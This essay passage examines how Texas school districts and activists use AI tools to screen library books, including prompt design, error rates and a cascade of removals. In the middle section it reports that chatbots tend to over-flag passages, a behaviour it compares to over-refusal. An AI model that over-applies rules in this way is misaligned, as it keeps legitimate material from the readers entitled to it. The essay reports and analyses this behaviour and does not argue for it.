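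PEN America's *The Bills Igniting Book Bans* mentions a Texas district that pulled *To Kill a Mockingbird* and 39 other titles after an AI review. The district, Leander, pulled the books in the autumn of 2025. J. Weekly reported that AI did the first part of a review of hundreds of books, and that administrators checked the results by hand before settling on about 40. The list included works by Frederick Douglass and James Baldwin, and *The Devil's Arithmetic*, Jane Yolen's novel about the Holocaust. District leaders told staff that the books were "simply on hold" while they sought guidance.

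According to PEN America, Leander was screening for content about diversity, equity and inclusion under another law, Senate Bill 12. The Texas Freedom to Read Project, quoted by the Authors Guild (2026), pointed out that this law restricts teaching and doesn't cover library materials. Leander's leaders said the removals kept the district's curriculum within the law, so they may have meant books used in lessons. But the project also reported that school administrators were using AI to check titles against Senate Bill 12, and a chatbot asked to find violations of a law can list them even when the law doesn't apply.

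In October 2025 the New Braunfels school board closed its middle and high school libraries during a review of more than 195,000 books and other resources, and reopened them after a public outcry. District records showed that staff had used or would use AI to review more than 3,000 books, K-12 Dive reported. About 1,500 books had been removed, restricted or moved to higher grades since June.

The software may not have selected all 1,500 books. Some entries in the records have labels such as "adult classics move up", and the Texas Freedom to Read Project thinks the district was targeting anything originally written for adults, according to PEN America. Staff could apply that rule without AI by checking a publisher's catalogue.

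The longest list, from the Christian group Recover America, has the weakest evidence of AI use. Dan Patrick, the lieutenant governor of Texas, was promoting it on 19 August 2026 when he claimed that 80 percent of the state's districts were not complying with Senate Bill 13 (Ardary, 2026, *Patrick to Texas school districts*). *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections* (Stroshane, 2026), written for the American Library Association, counts 2,266 titles on the list and calls it "primarily AI-generated", but offers no evidence for this. Activists could also have built a list that long by merging shorter ones.

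Patrick threatened legislation if districts kept the books. In response, Lubbock's school board stood by its parent-led library council and review process, according to *As activists, lawmakers call on public schools to remove books from libraries* (Burt, 2026).

### What people ask the software to find

The wording of the prompt matters a great deal, so the Texas Freedom to Read Project asked about both AI systems and prompts in its records requests to Texas districts. Some activists have published their prompts. 404 Media's *‘BLOCKADE’* describes a program that sends a book's text to a model from OpenAI or xAI and produces a report on it. The program includes a list of about 300 words, each with a severity score. It defines inappropriate material as "content offensive to conservative values" and instructs the model to give no explanation, so a reader of the report can't tell whether a book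 scored badly for a rape scene or for a character's politics.

BLOCKADE provides little evidence about what models learn from their training, because the program's creator wrote the objectors' norms into the instructions and the model applies them at a user's request. A progressive activist could use the same model to search for racist stereotypes.

Some evidence suggests that the models are stricter than the people using them. Brooke Stephens, a Utah activist who runs a site that rates books, asked several chatbots whether particular passages broke state law. Stephens found that AI "generally errs on the side of over-application", flagging passages that Stephens would have allowed. The trial was informal, but an activist who wants books removed has no obvious reason to invent that result. A librarian in New Braunfels similarly wrote that software from a company called Bookmarked seemed to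 flag a book for having "any content at all" instead of judging the whole book. This resembles the way chatbots over-refuse in response to surface cues.

Bookmarked worked with at least 150 Texas districts, but it isn't clear whether its software analyzed the contents of books. Its chief executive, Steve Wandler, told K-12 Dive that the version then in use did not, and that it compared titles with online publicity and with lists of books banned in other districts or circulated by groups such as Moms for Liberty and PEN America. But 404 Media reported that the company had promised AI content analysis in emails to New Braunfels. Wandler said that a version due in August would flag books by their content.

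In 2025, Texas legislator Hickland introduced *H.B. No. 4448*, a bill to make AI review of school library materials compulsory. An approved company would screen materials for sexual content before a school bought them, and a person would verify the results. The bill sets a threshold of 95 percent accuracy.

Even accurate software can raise many false alarms, because few books in a school library are likely to break the law. Suppose 200 of a library's 10,000 titles break it, and the software judges 95 percent of each group correctly. It would flag 190 of the books that break the law and 490 of the 9,800 that don't, so about 72 percent of the 680 flagged books would be legal. A careful person would have to read all 680 to catch those errors.

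### The officials' reasons and the critics'

Officials mostly say they lack time. If reading a book took five hours, the 3,000 books in New Braunfels's AI review would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of one person's full-time work. The law also gives a library advisory council only 90 days to make a recommendation on a challenge, according to the Texas Education Agency. Pupils can't borrow a challenged book until the review ends, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill, so a quick review that clears a book helps readers too.

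Fear is another reason districts use AI. Kasey Meehan of PEN America thinks superintendents and principals worry about losing their jobs over fights about books. Kevin Brown, who heads the Texas Association of School Administrators, said they were in a "no-win situation", criticised whether they removed a book or kept it. Administrators can cite screening software to defend their decisions. In emails to New Braunfels, Bookmarked promised a "truly defensible process".

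AI also makes books easier to challenge, which adds to the work that officials want it to reduce. BLOCKADE formats its reports as attachments for book challenges, and another product provides a scan of a book, with page numbers and excerpts, for $5. *Moms for Liberty unleashes AI watchdog on 13,000 school districts* (del Guidice, 2026) reported that the group has begun using AI to monitor the agendas of more than 13,000 school boards so that parents can object before a vote. That project covers school policies in general, but it also makes objecting easier. Because a challenged book stays off the shelf during the review, someone who files 500 challenges can keep 500 books from pupils for months even if every challenge fails.

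Critics argue that the task needs judgement that the software lacks. Schroeder and Winters, in *AI Harm Report*, wrote of Mason City that an algorithm cannot accurately assess context and artistic merit. This was a fair description of a 2023 chatbot working from titles alone. It is less convincing now, because a current model given a novel's full text could probably summarise its themes and find every sex scene better than a hurried administrator. The model still couldn't settle what a vague law means. The Authors Guild expects districts to reach different results, and better software would not prevent that.

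People usually check only the books that AI flags, and anyone who overrules a flag may have to justify that decision later. This weakens the officials' best defense, which is that AI only flags books and people decide. Jessica Horton, a Utah parent who monitors book challenges, told 404 Media that committees given a one-sided review become more inclined to remove the book. Horton has won some appeals by showing that reviews took passages out of context, so a determined parent can correct such mistakes in individual books.

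### Asking for merits instead

In October 2026, Stroshane tried the opposite request, asking ChatGPT to "summarize the educational merits" of individual titles from Patrick's list. Stroshane published the merits it listed for two of them, *Crank* and Erika Moen's *Let's Talk About It*, and describes the results as a "one-for-one rebuttal" of the claim that the books don't belong in schools.

Stroshane's prompt is as leading as the ones it was meant to expose. Asking for a book's merits assumes that it has some, just as asking for violations assumes that there are some. Stroshane says the prompt rests on an objective legal standard, since *Pico* let school boards remove books that were educationally unsuitable. A neutral version would ask whether the book suited pupils of a given age and request reasons for and against.

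The demonstration does show that a chatbot's answer can't serve as a verdict on a book. *Crank* could both contain material that a Texas official would call indecent and teach teenagers about addiction. ChatGPT could truthfully report both, so the wording of the question determines which one an administrator sees. Wording also mattered in Yu, Knox and Wang's experiment with challenged books, where the largest gap in warnings came from a question that presented the book as controversial.

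Stroshane did not run a controlled test, which would ask the same model several wordings of the question many times and count how often its recommendation changed. The test would also include unchallenged books and books with little educational value. If ChatGPT praised a joke book as warmly as it praised *Crank*, its praise would be weak evidence of *Crank*'s value. A district could run a small version of this test in an afternoon by asking the model to argue for keeping each flagged book before removing any.

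### How removals can lead to more removals

In an October 2026 report, PEN America found several cases in which AI tools selected books already banned elsewhere, and called the result a "snowball effect", according to Common Dreams' *Led by Florida and Texas, US Book Bans Surge to Record 12,000* (2026). The Authors Guild had warned of such a spiral in January 2026. In the full version of this spiral, districts remove a book, journalists report the removal, and companies train models on text that includes those reports. The models come to associate the title with controversy, and their answers lead other districts to remove it.

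| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Removals become public | Documented, though often only after records requests |
| Reports enter training text | Very likely, but companies don't publish enough to confirm it |
| Models associate titles with controversy | Supported by the book experiment, which didn't trace the cause |
| AI recommends books banned elsewhere | Documented by PEN America in several cases |
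| Training text caused those recommendations | Conjecture |

The last link is uncertain because a chatbot can select a book without having learned anything about it in training. It can find lists of banned books by searching the web, or an administrator can paste one into the prompt. Bookmarked's software, the best-documented loop, worked by comparing lists. PEN America compiles its list to oppose removals, but the software treated a book's inclusion on it as a reason to review the book.

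Districts were also copying one another without AI. PEN America describes how one Tennessee district's list of 400 removed titles circulated quietly among administrators elsewhere. AI may only have made the copying faster and harder to see.

How much the loop matters depends on how many further removals each one causes. Call the average R. One original decision leads to R copies, which lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the total is

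1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R).

If R were 0.5, each original decision would lead to a total of two removals, including its own, and half of the recorded removals would be copies. If R were 0.8, the total would be five, and four-fifths would be copies. If R were 1 or higher, removals would keep spreading until few districts still had the book. The real value of R is unknown, and PEN America found too few cases to estimate it.

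Even a modest R complicates comparisons between book challenges and chatbot behaviour. Suppose a researcher finds that chatbots are especially cautious about the books that Texas schools removed in 2025–26. The models might have absorbed the objectors' norms, but a similar model might also have helped choose the books. The overlap would then partly reflect similarities between the models. Challenge records from before Mason City don't have this problem, because models had no part in making them. The book experiment used lists from 2000 to 2023, nearly all of which predate the practice.

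Later records are still useful if researchers can tell which removals involved AI. That will be difficult, because Philomena Polefrone of PEN America told Common Dreams that thousands of the cases in the group's latest count came to light only through public information requests. If a district logged the tool, prompt and date for each removal, researchers could exclude the removals that involved AI, and parents could see what the district had asked the software.
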